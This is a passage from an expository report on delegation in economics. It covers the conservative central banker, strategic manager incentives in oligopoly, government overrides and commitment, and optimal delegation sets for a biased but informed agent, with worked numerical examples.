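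Matthew Canzoneri's *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (1984) studies central banks that know things the public doesn't. Rogoff reports that Canzoneri objected to the conservative banker because the public can never be certain of a central bank's preferences, so choosing a banker for those preferences isn't workable. According to Rogoff, he preferred to model the bank as having private information about its own forecasts. People who see high inflation may then be unable to tell whether the bank made an honest mistake or took advantage of them.

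Rogoff replied that people only need to be able to sort candidates into groups and know that bankers from one group are more likely to be cautious than bankers from another. They might judge by a candidate's choice of career, past statements, or friendships with other bankers. He compares this to how voters judge politicians by their records. He also cites a 1986 model by Barro, in which society does better on average by appointing someone it thinks can probably commit to low inflation.

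The running example supports this reply, at least when the groups differ enough. If a candidate from a conservative background is equally likely to have a weight of 1 or 3, the public will expect inflation of 0.6.

| Candidate's true weight | Average inflation | Average output above normal | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 4.10 |
| Average of the two | 0.6 | 0 | 3.69 |

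Appointing a banker from this group gives society an average loss of 3.69, which is still lower than the loss of 4 under a banker known to share its goals. Uncertainty about the banker's weight raises the loss, since a banker known to have a weight of 5/3 would lead people to expect the same inflation but would give a loss just under 3.5.

But the example also shows why the signals might be unreliable. Once people have agreed on their wages, society does better if a banker who seemed conservative turns out not to be. A government therefore has a reason to look for candidates who only seem conservative, and the public has a reason to suspect it of doing so. Past statements are especially weak evidence because anyone who wants the job can make them, while a long career is harder to fake. Rogoff's reply shows that uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the case for a conservative banker, but it doesn't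 show how well people can tell the candidates apart.

People may also be unsure what output level the banker is aiming for. Hefeker and Zimmer consider a banker whose output target is right on average but varies unpredictably, perhaps because the bank's board changes membership or the bank misjudges how much the economy can produce. Extra weight on inflation then has another use, because inflation is a clearly defined goal and a banker who concentrates on it gives less weight to a mistaken output target.

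The running example gives a simple formula for this case. Let society again be content with normal output, and let the banker's output target vary around normal with a variance of *v*. The best weight is then

*w* = 1 + *v*/2.

With a variance of 2, the best banker has a weight of 2. The loss is then 2.67, compared with 2 if the government knows its own goals and makes the decision itself. Caution reduces the damage an unpredictable agent does, but it doesn't give the government a reason to hire one. Using a fuller model in *Inflation Contracts and Inflation Targets under Uncertainty*, Muscatelli (1998) found that uncertainty about the bank's goals may make discretion better than delegation, but that a government that does delegate might still need a conservative banker.

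### When a bolder agent is more useful

The general argument does not require the agent to be cautious. In Rogoff's model, a cautious banker helps because people who expect caution ask for smaller wage increases. If people would respond better to boldness, the principal should want a bold agent.

John Vickers's *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (2009), which first appeared in 1985, describes a monopolist facing a possible competitor. Suppose the monopolist earns 10 if the competitor stays out, 4 if it enters and the monopolist accommodates it, and 2 if they fight a price war. The competitor gains by entering only if there is no price war. An owner who cares about profit would accommodate, so the competitor enters and the owner earns 4. If the owner has put a manager in charge who is known to hate losing customers, the competitor expects a fight and stays out. The owner earns 10, and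 the manager never has to start the price war. The chapter opens with an example from Schelling, who wrote that extortionists employ thugs or sadists to make their threats believable.

The same thing can happen between firms that are already competing. Suppose two firms with no production costs each decide how much to produce, and the market price is 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is their combined output. If both owners maximise profit, each firm produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9.

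Suppose one owner hires a manager who likes making sales and values each unit sold at 1/4 more than its price. If the rival knows this, it expects the manager to produce a lot and produces only 1/4 itself. The manager produces 1/2, the price falls to 1/4, and the owner earns 1/8. The owner has gained by handing the decision to someone who doesn't maximise profit. But once the rival has settled on 1/4, the owner would like to cut the firm's output to 3/8, which would raise its profit to 9/64. As with the central bank, the arrangement fails if the rival expects the owner to take the decision back.

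Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed that both owners will want to do this, although it leaves both worse off. In their model, owners can pay managers partly for revenue, which encourages a manager to ignore some of the cost of production. In the example without costs, a reward for units sold has the same effect. If both owners choose their managers' incentives this way, each firm produces 2/5, the price falls to 1/5, and each owner earns only 2/25. If only one owner went back to a profit-maximising manager, that owner would not gain, because the rival's aggressive manager would take more of the market.

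Under price competition, an owner gains from the opposite kind of manager. Suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products, and each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. A manager reluctant to chase sales charges a little more. The rival can then charge more too, which sends some customers back. The table compares profits in the two cases when each owner who delegates chooses the manager whose goals suit that owner best.

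| Owners who hire a manager with different goals | Profit when firms choose quantities | Profit when firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.111 each | 0.444 each |
| One | 0.125 (rival 0.063) | 0.446 (rival 0.460) |
| Both | 0.080 each | 0.463 each |

When firms compete on price, an owner who delegates gains only slightly, and the rival gains more. Both do better still if both delegate, at their customers' expense. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same reversal, with delegation making quantity-setting firms behave more like perfect competitors and price-setting firms more like a cartel.

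These results depend on the rival knowing the manager's incentives, much as Rogoff's result depends on the public knowing the banker's. Fershtman and Judd argue that managers would learn one another's incentives through repeated dealings, and that every owner would want them to be known. Owners also need uncertainty about the market as a reason to let a manager decide, since without it they could order a fixed level of output. But uncertainty about costs can also limit how far an owner wants to distort the manager's judgement. In Fershtman and Judd's model, when the firms' costs vary more and move less closely together, owners choose managers whose goals are closer to profit. For a similar reason, Rogoff's ideal banker becomes less conservative as shocks get larger.

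The distortion also disappears when the owner has no rival worth influencing. A monopolist has no rivals, so its owner wants a manager who maximises profit. Managers' incentives likewise approach pure profit maximisation as the number of competing firms grows.

Even in monetary policy, a cautious agent may not be the useful one. In Velasco and Guzzo's *The Case for a Populist Banker*, which models economies where a few large unions set wages, the best central banker doesn't care about inflation at all. This is probably because a large union knows its wage claims will affect inflation if the central bank is willing to inflate to protect jobs, so a union whose members dislike inflation has a reason to ask for less. Small unions would ignore this effect, because none of them could change the inflation rate much on its own.

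However, *Revisiting the Case for a Populist Central Banker* shows that this result depends on unions bargaining over real wages (wages adjusted for prices). If they bargain over money wages, as in the running example, a banker who ignores inflation is ideal only when a single union covers all workers. With several unions, inflation under such a banker rises in proportion to the number of unions, and appointing one may leave society worse off.

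## What happens when the principal can take the authority back

A conservative central banker or a manager who hates losing customers is useful only if other people expect the principal not to interfere. But governments write the laws that make central banks independent, and can usually rewrite them.

### When overriding the banker is free

Suppose the government in the running example appoints a banker with a weight of 2 but can reverse any decision at no cost. If people believe that it won't intervene, they expect inflation of 0.5, and society's expected loss is 3.47. Once they have agreed on wages, the government would do better to override the banker and choose the inflation rate that it prefers. Average inflation would then be 0.75, and the expected loss would fall to 3.13.

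That gain depends on surprise, but people who understand the government's position will expect the reversal. Average inflation therefore returns to its discretionary level of 1, and society's loss is 4, the same as if the government had appointed a banker who shares its goals. The banker's weight no longer matters, even if the banker cares only about inflation, because the government would reverse every decision it disagreed with.

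The government may also override the cautious banker to lower inflation, because after a good shock the banker cuts inflation by less than society would like.

### When overriding the banker is costly

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) considers a government that can override its banker but pays a fixed cost each time. (Aghion and Tirole also study costly reversal, but as a way to protect an agent's effort.) To see when the government would pay, let *a* now stand for the inflation rate that would bring output all the way up to society's target:

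*a* = 1 + *pᵉ* − *e*.

Society's loss is then (*p* − *a*)² + *p*². The government would choose *a*/2, which gives a loss of *a*²/2. A banker with a weight of *w* chooses *a*/(1 + *w*), which gives a loss of *a*²(1 + *w*²)/(1 + *w*)². The government's gain from reversing the banker is the difference between the two losses:

*a*²(*w* − 1)² / (2(1 + *w*)²).

For a banker with a weight of 2, this is *a*²/18. If an override costs 1, the government gains from it only when *a* is above 4.24 or below −4.24. With expected inflation held at 0.5, that requires a shock below about −2.7 or above about 5.7. The shocks in the running example are +2 and −2, so the government would never override the banker.

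If larger shocks were possible, people would expect inflation above 0.5. A bad shock can be smaller than a good one and still trigger an override, so if the two were equally likely, overrides would raise inflation more often than they lowered it. The higher expected inflation would make the government want more inflation in every year and bring the threshold of −2.7 closer to zero.

By the same formula, a more cautious banker needs more protection. The gain from a reversal is *a*²/18 when the banker's weight is 2, four times as large when it is 5, and nine times as large when the banker cares only about inflation. Bodea and Garriga (2022) similarly argue in *Central bank independence in Latin America* that challenges to a central bank's independence intensify as its preferences move away from the government's. They also expect the intensity to depend on the procedural hurdles to changing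 the law.

### Why the banker gives way

In Lohmann's model, the government never has to override the banker, because the banker anticipates the threat. The government's loss exceeds its minimum by twice the square of the gap between actual inflation and the rate the government would choose. If an override adds *c* to that loss, the government will tolerate any inflation rate within √(*c*/2) of its own choice. When *c* is 1, the margin is 0.71.

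Suppose people expect inflation of 0.5 and the shock is −5. A banker with a weight of 2 would set inflation at 2.17 if the government could not overrule the decision, while the government would choose 3.25. Because the government can overrule it, the banker sets inflation at 2.54, just close enough to the government's choice to avoid being overruled. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann (2003) describes the banker as giving way up to the point of indifference between accommodating the government and being dismissed. So a central bank that no government has ever overruled may still have changed its policy to avoid being overruled. If the banker misjudged how much the government would lose by overruling the decision, the government might do so.

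A threat of this kind is most useful when emergencies are rare. Suppose the shock is zero in 96 percent of years, −10 in 2 percent and +10 in 2 percent. The variance is still 4, so without an override the loss under the best banker is still 3.47. The table shows what happens under different override penalties if the government instead appoints a banker who cares only about inflation.

| Cost of an override | Average inflation | Inflation after a shock of −10 | Society's expected loss |
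|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 5.56 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| Override impossible | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With a penalty of 1 for overriding the banker, the loss is almost as low as the 3 under the ideal rule. The banker keeps inflation at zero in ordinary years and gives way in emergencies. These concessions hardly affect what people expect, because emergencies are rare and the two kinds largely cancel out. If there is no penalty, the banker has to give way in ordinary years too, and people build that into their wages. If the government cannot override the banker at all, society gets no help in emergencies.

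With the original shocks of +2 and −2, by contrast, no override cost improves on the best banker whom the government cannot override. Half of all years are then bad, so any concession the banker makes in bad years raises expected inflation considerably. A finite cost is better only if there are exceptionally bad years that are also rare.

Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that a government could use Lohmann's solution in practice. Her strongest results require the government to choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override precisely. In the table's example, any cost from 0.1 to 10 gives a better result than the best independent banker, which suggests that the cost doesn't have to be exactly right. But people still have to believe that the government will intervene in an emergency, and only then.

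Mihov and Sibert propose a committee instead. It has two members with overlapping terms. Some appointees always vote for zero inflation, while others want what society wants, and nobody can tell which kind a new member is. New members of the second kind often vote for zero inflation to build a reputation, but vote for what society wants when a shock is large enough. The committee therefore responds mainly to large shocks, as Lohmann's banker does, and the government never has to step in.

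### Override clauses in law

Some countries have written an override into their central bank laws. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act of 1989 required the central bank to aim for stable prices, but Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, note that Section 12 also let the government override the bank. Mihov and Sibert wrote in 2002 that the British Treasury could instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Canadian and Australian laws have also let ministers direct the central bank. Some details in the 1995 and 2002 descriptions may now be out of date.

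The British wording shows why such clauses are hard to write. Mihov and Sibert point out that people are unlikely to agree on which circumstances are extreme, so an opportunistic government could use the clause in an ordinary downturn. In Lohmann's model, the wording matters less than how much using the clause hurts the government. A clause that lets ministers act whenever they like may still protect the bank if using it would embarrass them enough. Even a narrow clause may fail if ministers can stretch it without anyone objecting.

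### The objection that delegation only moves the problem

So far this report has taken the difficulty of overriding the agent as given. But a government that cannot keep a promise about inflation may be equally unable to keep a promise to leave its central banker alone. The economist Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the incentive to go back on a plan but "merely relocate it". He also argued that a central bank could offset shocks while still keeping average inflation low. According to Mihov and Sibert, McCallum thinks that some central bankers see that chasing extra output is futile and refrain from it. If he is right, society needs a central banker who understands the problem more than it needs one with unusual preferences.

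Jensen (1997) modeled the objection in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, and Rotondi (2000), a reply with the same main title, restates the algebra. In the model, the government announces a penalty that its central banker will face for inflation. After people have agreed their wages, the government can change the penalty, but it then suffers a loss that rises with the square of the change.

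In the running example without shocks, a penalty rate of 1 would remove the inflation bias if the government kept to it. If changing the penalty adds nothing to the government's loss, the government abolishes it, and inflation is 1 as before. If the squared change in the penalty has the same weight in the loss as squared inflation, the government announces a rate of 1.2 and later cuts it to 0.8, as everyone expected. Inflation is then 0.2, and the loss is 1.2 instead of 2. Inflation gets closer to zero as the weight on the change increases, but reaches zero only if that weight is infinite.

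Jensen also found that these costs can undermine the government's reputation. With the cost just described, a government in the running example can sustain zero inflation only if it gives next period's loss at least five sixths as much weight as today's, compared with half without delegation. Delegation reduces the gain from breaking a promise from 0.5 to 0.17, but it reduces the harm from the distrust that follows even more, from 1 to 0.2, so the government is less likely to protect its reputation.

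The claim that only an infinite cost is enough depends on how the cost rises with the size of the change. In Jensen's model, a small change to the penalty costs almost nothing, so the government always makes one. With a fixed cost, as in Lohmann's model, any amount above 0.5 would stop the government from changing the penalty in this example, because it could gain at most 0.5. Jensen's model does not explain why changing the arrangement should cost anything.

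Rogoff reports an even more sceptical view, in which the central bank is a "mere veil" for the government. On this view, the government would overrule the bank as soon as the bank seriously acted against its interests. If the two seem to disagree and the government does not step in, it must be protecting its own reputation. Rogoff says this argument can't be dismissed lightly. If it is right, appointing a conservative banker achieves nothing that the government's reputation could not achieve alone.

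### Delay, divided power and audiences

Rogoff's main answer is that legislation is slow. Surprise inflation is useful only until people renegotiate their wages, so the government doesn't have to bind itself forever. If it takes a year to repeal the central bank's independence and most wage agreements last less than a year, workers will see the change coming and ask for higher wages. Persson and Tabellini, whom Rotondi quotes, similarly argue that changing the institution only has to be difficult within the life of existing contracts.

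Rogoff concedes that if a legislature unanimously wanted to reverse the central bank's decision, nobody would use the right to delay it. He thinks the explanation for delay must involve who gains and who loses. Unexpected inflation helps debtors at the expense of creditors, so some legislators will usually have a reason to object.

The German central bank, the Bundesbank, had a stronger form of this protection. According to Lohmann, the regional governments appointed most of the bank's council and controlled the second chamber of parliament, which had to agree to any change in the bank's legal independence. They paid little attention to inflation, but they wanted to keep their power to make appointments, which gave them their own reason to keep the federal government out. The federal government won changes to the system in 1957 and 1992, but only after delays and with some political damage.

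*How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino, 2008) reports two studies, Moser (1999) and Keefer and Stasavage (2003), which found that delegation strengthens commitment when several people or bodies with different preferences can each block a change. This answers McCallum only for governments divided in this way.

Lohmann also argues that an override hurts the government because people are watching. A policymaker who breaks a vague promise about inflation can claim that people misunderstood it, but dismissing a central banker makes front-page news. Voters may then turn against the government, workers may demand higher wages, and investors may move their money abroad, penalties that Lohmann calls audience costs. These penalties partly answer the objection that delegation merely moves the problem, because people notice a dismissal more easily than a small departure from a good monetary policy.

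How much a government or central bank suffers for breaking a commitment depends on its audience. Lohmann gives the example of a French government that ties the franc to the German mark. After German unification, the Bundesbank set its policy to suit German needs, and France might have had good reasons to abandon the link, but voters would probably have seen only a humiliating failure. By contrast, the Bundesbank regularly missed the money-growth targets it had announced each year since 1973, and its reputation did not suffer because it explained the reasons to specialists who could tell a good excuse from a bad one. Those specialists were too few, however, to threaten a government at an election.

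Audience costs still depend on expectations, so they share some of reputation's weaknesses. If voters stop caring whether the government dismisses its central banker, the protection disappears even though the law hasn't changed. Lohmann accepts that these audiences are hard to reproduce in other countries. A country that copies the Bundesbank's statute can't also copy the regional governments and specialists who made the statute effective.

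Perino answers McCallum without assuming that delegation is harder to reverse than any other law. In his model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project but would rather not pay once the firm has finished. The government can put the promise into a law that costs as much to repeal as to pass, and it will then pay as long as payment costs less than repeal.

If everyone knows the project's value from the start, the government gains nothing by handing the payment decision to an official, as McCallum would predict. But if the value is uncertain, a fixed promise makes the government pay as much for a nearly worthless project as for an excellent one. An official who can take the value into account will pay less for a poor project, and the firm, foreseeing this, will put less effort into it. A law that gives the official this decision therefore does more good than a fixed promise,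 so the government is willing to spend more on making it hard to repeal.

Perino's ideal official wants exactly what the government wanted before the firm started work, so the official does not need unusual preferences. The official helps only because the government's wishes change once the work is done. Perino assumes that the official won't also be tempted to withhold payment. In the monetary case, the government would have to find someone who resists a temptation it feels itself, such as Rogoff's conservative banker.

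Rotondi examines whether the banker's own reputation can discourage the government from changing the terms of the appointment. If an independent banker can become known for delivering low inflation, the government has less to gain by changing them. Rotondi finds that the costs of changing the terms can then be high without being prohibitive.

### Commitments that may lapse

Some commitments can be broken, but people expect them to hold most of the time. Debortoli and Nunes (2007), in *Loose Commitment*, model a planner who makes promises and occasionally defaults on them. The probability of default in each period is fixed in one version of the model and depends on the state of the economy in another.

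Suppose the shocks in the running example are again +2 and −2, and the government appoints a banker with a weight of 2. Everyone knows there is a fixed probability that the government will take over after people have agreed their wages.

| Chance that the government takes over | Expected inflation | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.47 |
| 10 percent | 0.54 | 3.50 |
| 50 percent | 0.71 | 3.66 |
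| 100 percent | 1 | 4 |

The benefit of delegation shrinks gradually as a takeover becomes more likely. Even if the government has a 50% chance of taking over, society keeps almost two thirds of the gain, partly because a takeover does some good: the government responds better to shocks than the cautious banker does. So a principal can gain from a cautious agent without perfect commitment, as long as people don't expect a takeover every time.

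The example assumes that takeovers happen at random, but a real government is more likely to take over when it has more to gain. In *Accounting for Credibility* (Bocola, Chaumont and colleagues, 2026), the government gives its central bank an inflation target but is later tempted to revoke it and raise revenue by creating money. Whether it does so depends on shocks to the public finances and on how much it would lose by breaking its promise. The economy moves between periods when the bank keeps to its target and periods when the government interferes, and the relationship between inflation and public debt differs between the two. Bocola and colleagues use this difference to interpret the history of Colombia, Chile and the United States.

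The best goal for a government to give its central bank can also depend on how well the bank can keep its promises. Nunes, in *Delegation and Loose Commitment*, found that inflation targeting works much better as this ability increases, while some other targets do not necessarily work better.

### Waiting before committing

A government that hasn't committed itself today can still do so next year. Haubrich and Ritter argue that most of the debate ignores this and treats the choice between rules and discretion as if governments made it once and for all. They compare commitment to an irreversible investment, such as a factory. A company may sensibly put off building a profitable factory, because waiting lets it avoid building just before demand collapses.

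In Haubrich and Ritter's basic model, the government observes the current shock and then decides whether to bind itself to zero inflation forever. With the numbers they choose, permanent zero inflation would be better than permanent discretion, whatever the current shock. But when the government can wait, it chooses discretion in about 30 percent of cases. It commits only if the shock is smaller than about 1.02 in either direction, although zero inflation would give a lower loss in the current year for any shock up to about 1.22. For shocks between those values, it accepts a slightly worse result now to avoid being bound next year if a large shock arrives.

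More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. When Haubrich and Ritter raised the variance of the shocks by 10 percent, the share of cases in which the government committed fell from about 70 to 65 percent. But the delays in their example are short. A government had only about a 0.25 percent chance of still being uncommitted after five years, or 0.55 percent with the larger shocks. They expect longer delays in economies where shocks last and discretion stays useful.

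Haubrich and Ritter then let the government break its commitment if it accepts a penalty, and also impose a penalty for committing in the first place. Some shocks are now large enough to discourage an uncommitted government from committing, but too small to make a committed government break its commitment. Two governments facing the same economy can therefore follow different policies because of what they did earlier. If the penalty for committing is too large, the government never commits. But raising the penalty for breaking a commitment hardly affects its willingness to make one, because it expects to break it only rarely.

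The rule in this model is as rigid as possible, since it requires zero inflation whatever happens. A cautious banker who still responds to shocks would give the government fewer reasons to regret its commitment, so the government should gain less by waiting.

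## Delegating to an agent who knows more but wants something else

In Rogoff's model, the banker knows nothing that the government doesn't. Both can see the shock, and the government hands over the decision only because of what workers expect. By contrast, the economist Bengt Holmström, first in 1977 and then in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984), studied a case where the agent knows something the principal needs to know and nobody outside the relationship is trying to predict the decision.

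The principal cannot pay the agent more for some actions than for others. It can only choose a delegation set, the list or range of actions the agent may take, and let the agent pick from it. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, explain that without such payments the principal's design problem reduces to choosing this set. If the principal instead asked for a report and applied a fixed rule to it, an agent who knew the rule would send whichever report led to the action he liked best. The result would be the same as letting him choose directly from the actions the rule could produce.

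The model assumes that the principal will not interfere with the agent's choice. It doesn't explain why the principal would keep this promise.

### A reservoir with a cautious engineer

Suppose a town council has to set the water level in a reservoir, measured on a scale from 0, the lowest level that could be right, to 1, the highest. The right level, *t*, depends on how much snow is about to melt, and the council considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The council's engineer knows *t*, but he worries more about floods and prefers a level of *t* − *b*, which is too low for the council by the same amount however much snow melts. If *a* is the level chosen, the council's loss is (*a* − *t*)² and the engineer's is (*a* − *t* + *b*)².

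If the council decides alone, it chooses 0.5 and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the engineer complete freedom, the engineer always sets the level *b* too low and the loss is *b*².

The council can do better by setting a floor, *f*. The engineer then chooses *t* − *b* if this is above the floor and *f* if it isn't, so the floor binds whenever *t* is below *f* + *b*. The council's average loss is

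∫₀^(*f*+*b*) (*f* − *t*)² d*t* + (1 − *f* − *b*)*b*² = (*f*³ + *b*³)/3 + (1 − *f* − *b*)*b*².

The derivative of this with respect to *f* is *f*² − *b*², so the best floor is *f* = *b*. Substituting this gives a loss of

*b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

We can also see this without calculus. When the engineer chooses the floor, the council learns only that *t* is between 0 and *f* + *b*. The council's own best choice would then be the middle of that range, which equals *f* only if *f* = *b*. The best limit is the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the limit was binding. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state this same condition for a much wider class of preferences.

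When *b* is 0.2, the floor is 0.2 and binds in 40 percent of cases. In those cases the level is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the average loss is 0.013 instead of 0.04. The council doesn't need a ceiling, because the engineer never wants a level above 0.8.

| Council's average loss | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
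| Asks for advice, then decides | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Gives the engineer complete freedom | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Gives him freedom above the best floor | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.075 |

Complete freedom is worse than no delegation once *b* exceeds about 0.29. With a floor, delegation remains worthwhile until *b* reaches 0.5. At that point the floor is also 0.5, and the engineer always chooses it because he never wants anything higher.

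A more complicated rule would not help. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, study the same model with an agent who prefers higher actions, so their best limit is a ceiling of 1 − *b* instead of a floor of *b*. They allow rules that choose partly at random, and prove that the randomness always hurts the principal more than it helps. It could discourage the agent from choosing actions the principal dislikes, because the agent dislikes uncertainty, but the principal dislikes uncertainty too.

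### Why advice loses information

If the council asked the engineer what he knows and then decided for itself, it could not rely on the exact numbers he reported. If it believed whatever he said, he would report a value 0.2 below the truth. The council would expect this and add 0.2 back, so he would have to understate the value even further.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser whose interests differ from the principal's can still convey some information. In equilibrium, where each side does its best given how the other behaves, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

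When *b* is 0.2, the engineer can credibly tell the council at most whether *t* is above or below 0.9. The council sets the level at 0.95 if he says above and 0.45 if he says below. If *t* is exactly 0.9, he wants 0.7, which is equally far from both levels. He prefers the higher level if *t* is above 0.9 and the lower one if it is below, so he has no reason to lie. The average loss is 0.061. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the council learns nothing from him.

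The engineer gives the low message in 90 percent of cases, and the council learns little from it. The high message is precise and therefore much more useful, because a cautious adviser would not recommend a high level unless it was clearly needed.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that the principal should delegate fully rather than ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An agent who only advises holds back information because he expects the principal to use it against his wishes. If he decides himself, he uses everything he knows, and the principal loses only from his bias. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes the distortion in advice as an order of magnitude larger than the distortion in the agent's own decisions. In the reservoir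 example, reducing *b* from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the loss from full delegation by three quarters, from 0.01 to 0.0025, but cuts the loss from advice by only about half, from 0.031 to 0.016.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The reason is probably similar, since an agent whose choice might be vetoed has to consider how the principal will react.

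But the case for delegation over advice has limits. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that advice can be more informative if the size or direction of the agent's bias depends on facts that only the agent knows, or if some advisers dislike lying. In their laboratory experiment, workers usually told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it only when those interests conflicted, so their advice was more informative than the simplest equilibria predicted. The figure of 0.061 may therefore make advice look worse than it would be with real advisers.

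Advice can also work as well as delegation when the decision is yes or no. *Accept or reject* finds that informative advice leads to the same outcome as handing over authority when the principal has no information of its own. A council advised to open a gate can only open it or leave it shut, whereas it could adjust a recommended water level by 0.2.

### What the promise not to interfere is worth

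Suppose the council has set the floor and the engineer chooses a level of 0.5. The council can work out that *t* is 0.7 and would like to raise the level. If he expects it to do this, his choice becomes only advice, and the council's loss rises from 0.029 to 0.061. When he chooses the floor of 0.2, the council has no reason to change the level, because 0.2 is then its own best guess too. It therefore has to restrain itself only when he chooses a level above the floor.

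Goltsman and colleagues also consider whether a neutral mediator could replace the promise. The mediator hears the agent's report in private and makes a recommendation that the principal can ignore. When *b* is 0.2, the mediator could ask the engineer whether *t* is above 0.8. If he says yes, it would recommend 0.8. If he says no, it would recommend 0.8 one time in sixteen and 0.4 otherwise.

These false alarms help by making the council respond less strongly. If the council knew that *t* was above 0.8, it would choose 0.9, and an engineer who knew that *t* was only slightly above 0.8 would then say no. Because some recommendations are false alarms, the council's best choice is 0.8, and the engineer is willing to tell the truth. The council's average loss is *b*(1 − *b*)/3, or 0.053. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no non-binding procedure does better. This procedure improves on ordinary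 advice but is still worse than giving the engineer complete freedom.

The council might instead keep its promise because it wants to protect its reputation. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek model a principal who deals with a long series of agents, each of whom stays only briefly. In the reservoir example, overruling the engineer would gain the council 0.04 today. If later engineers then only gave advice, the council would lose an extra 0.0315 in each later period. It therefore keeps its promise if it gives each period at least 56 percent as much weight as the one before. They find that, when the bias is small, delegation up to a limit is best for almost every distribution of the facts. But a principal restrained only by reputation faces the same problems as a central bank that relies on reputation.

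### Caution as a cost

With the best floor, the council's loss rises steadily with *b* until delegation is no longer worthwhile. Given two equally well-informed engineers with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the council should choose the first and lose 0.009 instead of 0.029. An engineer who shared its goals would be better still, because the loss would be zero. This ranking follows the ally principle, which Ball and Gao confirm for agents who are already informed, but not always for those who have to make an effort to learn the facts.

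A principal that has to accept a more biased agent should give that agent less freedom. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof give an example with three projects. The manager and worker agree on the best project in three equally likely situations and disagree in a fourth, and only the worker knows which situation they are in. With the payoffs in the experiment, the manager should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70 percent. Between about 52 and 70 percent, the manager should rule out the project that the worker prefers when they disagree. Below that, the manager should permit only one project, which means not delegating.

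The engineer's caution is therefore a drawback that the council tolerates for the sake of his knowledge and limits with the floor. With the conservative central banker, caution is itself the benefit, because wages respond to what people expect the banker to do, while snow is unaffected by what anyone expects of the engineer. Ball and Gao list Rogoff's model separately, among those in which misaligned preferences help for other reasons.

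The two cases also call for different limits. The council's floor makes the engineer act less cautiously. A similar floor under the banker's inflation rate could raise the inflation people expect and defeat the purpose of appointing a cautious banker. Governments use limits in monetary and fiscal policy, but mainly to guard against the decision-maker's temptation to go too far.

Larger shocks made the ideal banker less conservative, but greater uncertainty gives the council more reason to delegate to the same cautious engineer. If the range of possible water levels doubles while the engineer's bias stays at 0.2, the council's loss from deciding alone rises from 0.083 to 0.333, but its loss from delegating with the floor rises only from 0.029 to 0.035. The floor also binds half as often.

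Dessein identified an exception that brings the two models closer together. The principal sometimes gains by giving the decision to an intermediary instead of the informed agent. Suppose the council appoints a manager who knows no more than it does but prefers levels 0.15 below the right one. The engineer prefers a level only 0.05 below the manager's, so he can give the manager more precise advice, distinguishing three intervals instead of two. The council loses 0.016 because the advice is still imprecise and 0.0225 because the manager is cautious, for a total of 0.038, compared with 0.061 if it hears the engineer's advice and decides for itself.

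The manager has no special knowledge, so the council gains only from the manager's caution, which makes the engineer more willing to speak openly. This is again a commitment problem, since the council would do better if it could promise to correct the engineer's advice less. Delegating to the manager gives a slightly lower loss than the 0.040 from giving the engineer complete freedom. But a council that can commit to not overriding the manager can presumably also commit to accept any choice the engineer makes above a floor, which lowers the loss to 0.029.

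### When a single range is best

The floor in the reservoir example leaves the engineer a single unbroken range of levels to choose from. According to Ball and Gao, Holmström proved that such a range is best when every state is equally likely, losses are squared and the bias is constant. Later work relaxed these assumptions one at a time. Alonso and Matouschek give conditions under which a range is best when the bias can vary with the facts, and show that these conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

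Sometimes the principal does better by ruling out intermediate choices. Suppose the right water level is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the engineer wants a level 0.4 below it. If the council lets him choose any level from 0 upward, he sets 0.6 when the right level is 1, and the average loss is 0.08. If it allows only 0 and 1, he sets 1 when that is the right level, because 1 is closer than 0 to the 0.6 he wants, and the average loss falls to zero.

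A gap helps here because the intermediate levels are never right. When the bias is constant, Ball and Gao's condition for a single range requires that the probability not change too sharply from one state to the next, though a smaller bias allows sharper changes.

A single range can also be a poor choice when the agent's bias depends strongly on the state. Suppose the engineer is timid and wants the level to move only a third as far from 0.5 as it should. If the right level is 0.8, he prefers 0.6. With complete freedom he keeps the level between about 0.33 and 0.67, and the council's average loss is 0.037. A narrower range would only make him respond less.

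The council can do better by allowing only two levels, 0.25 and 0.75. The engineer chooses the lower one when *t* is below 0.5 and the higher one when it is above, so the loss falls to 0.021. Both levels are more extreme than any he would choose for himself. Like the host who gave extra weight to the after-effects of wine, he responds too little to the occasion. The council can correct this kind of caution by ruling out moderate choices, whereas the engineer with a constant bias only needed a floor.

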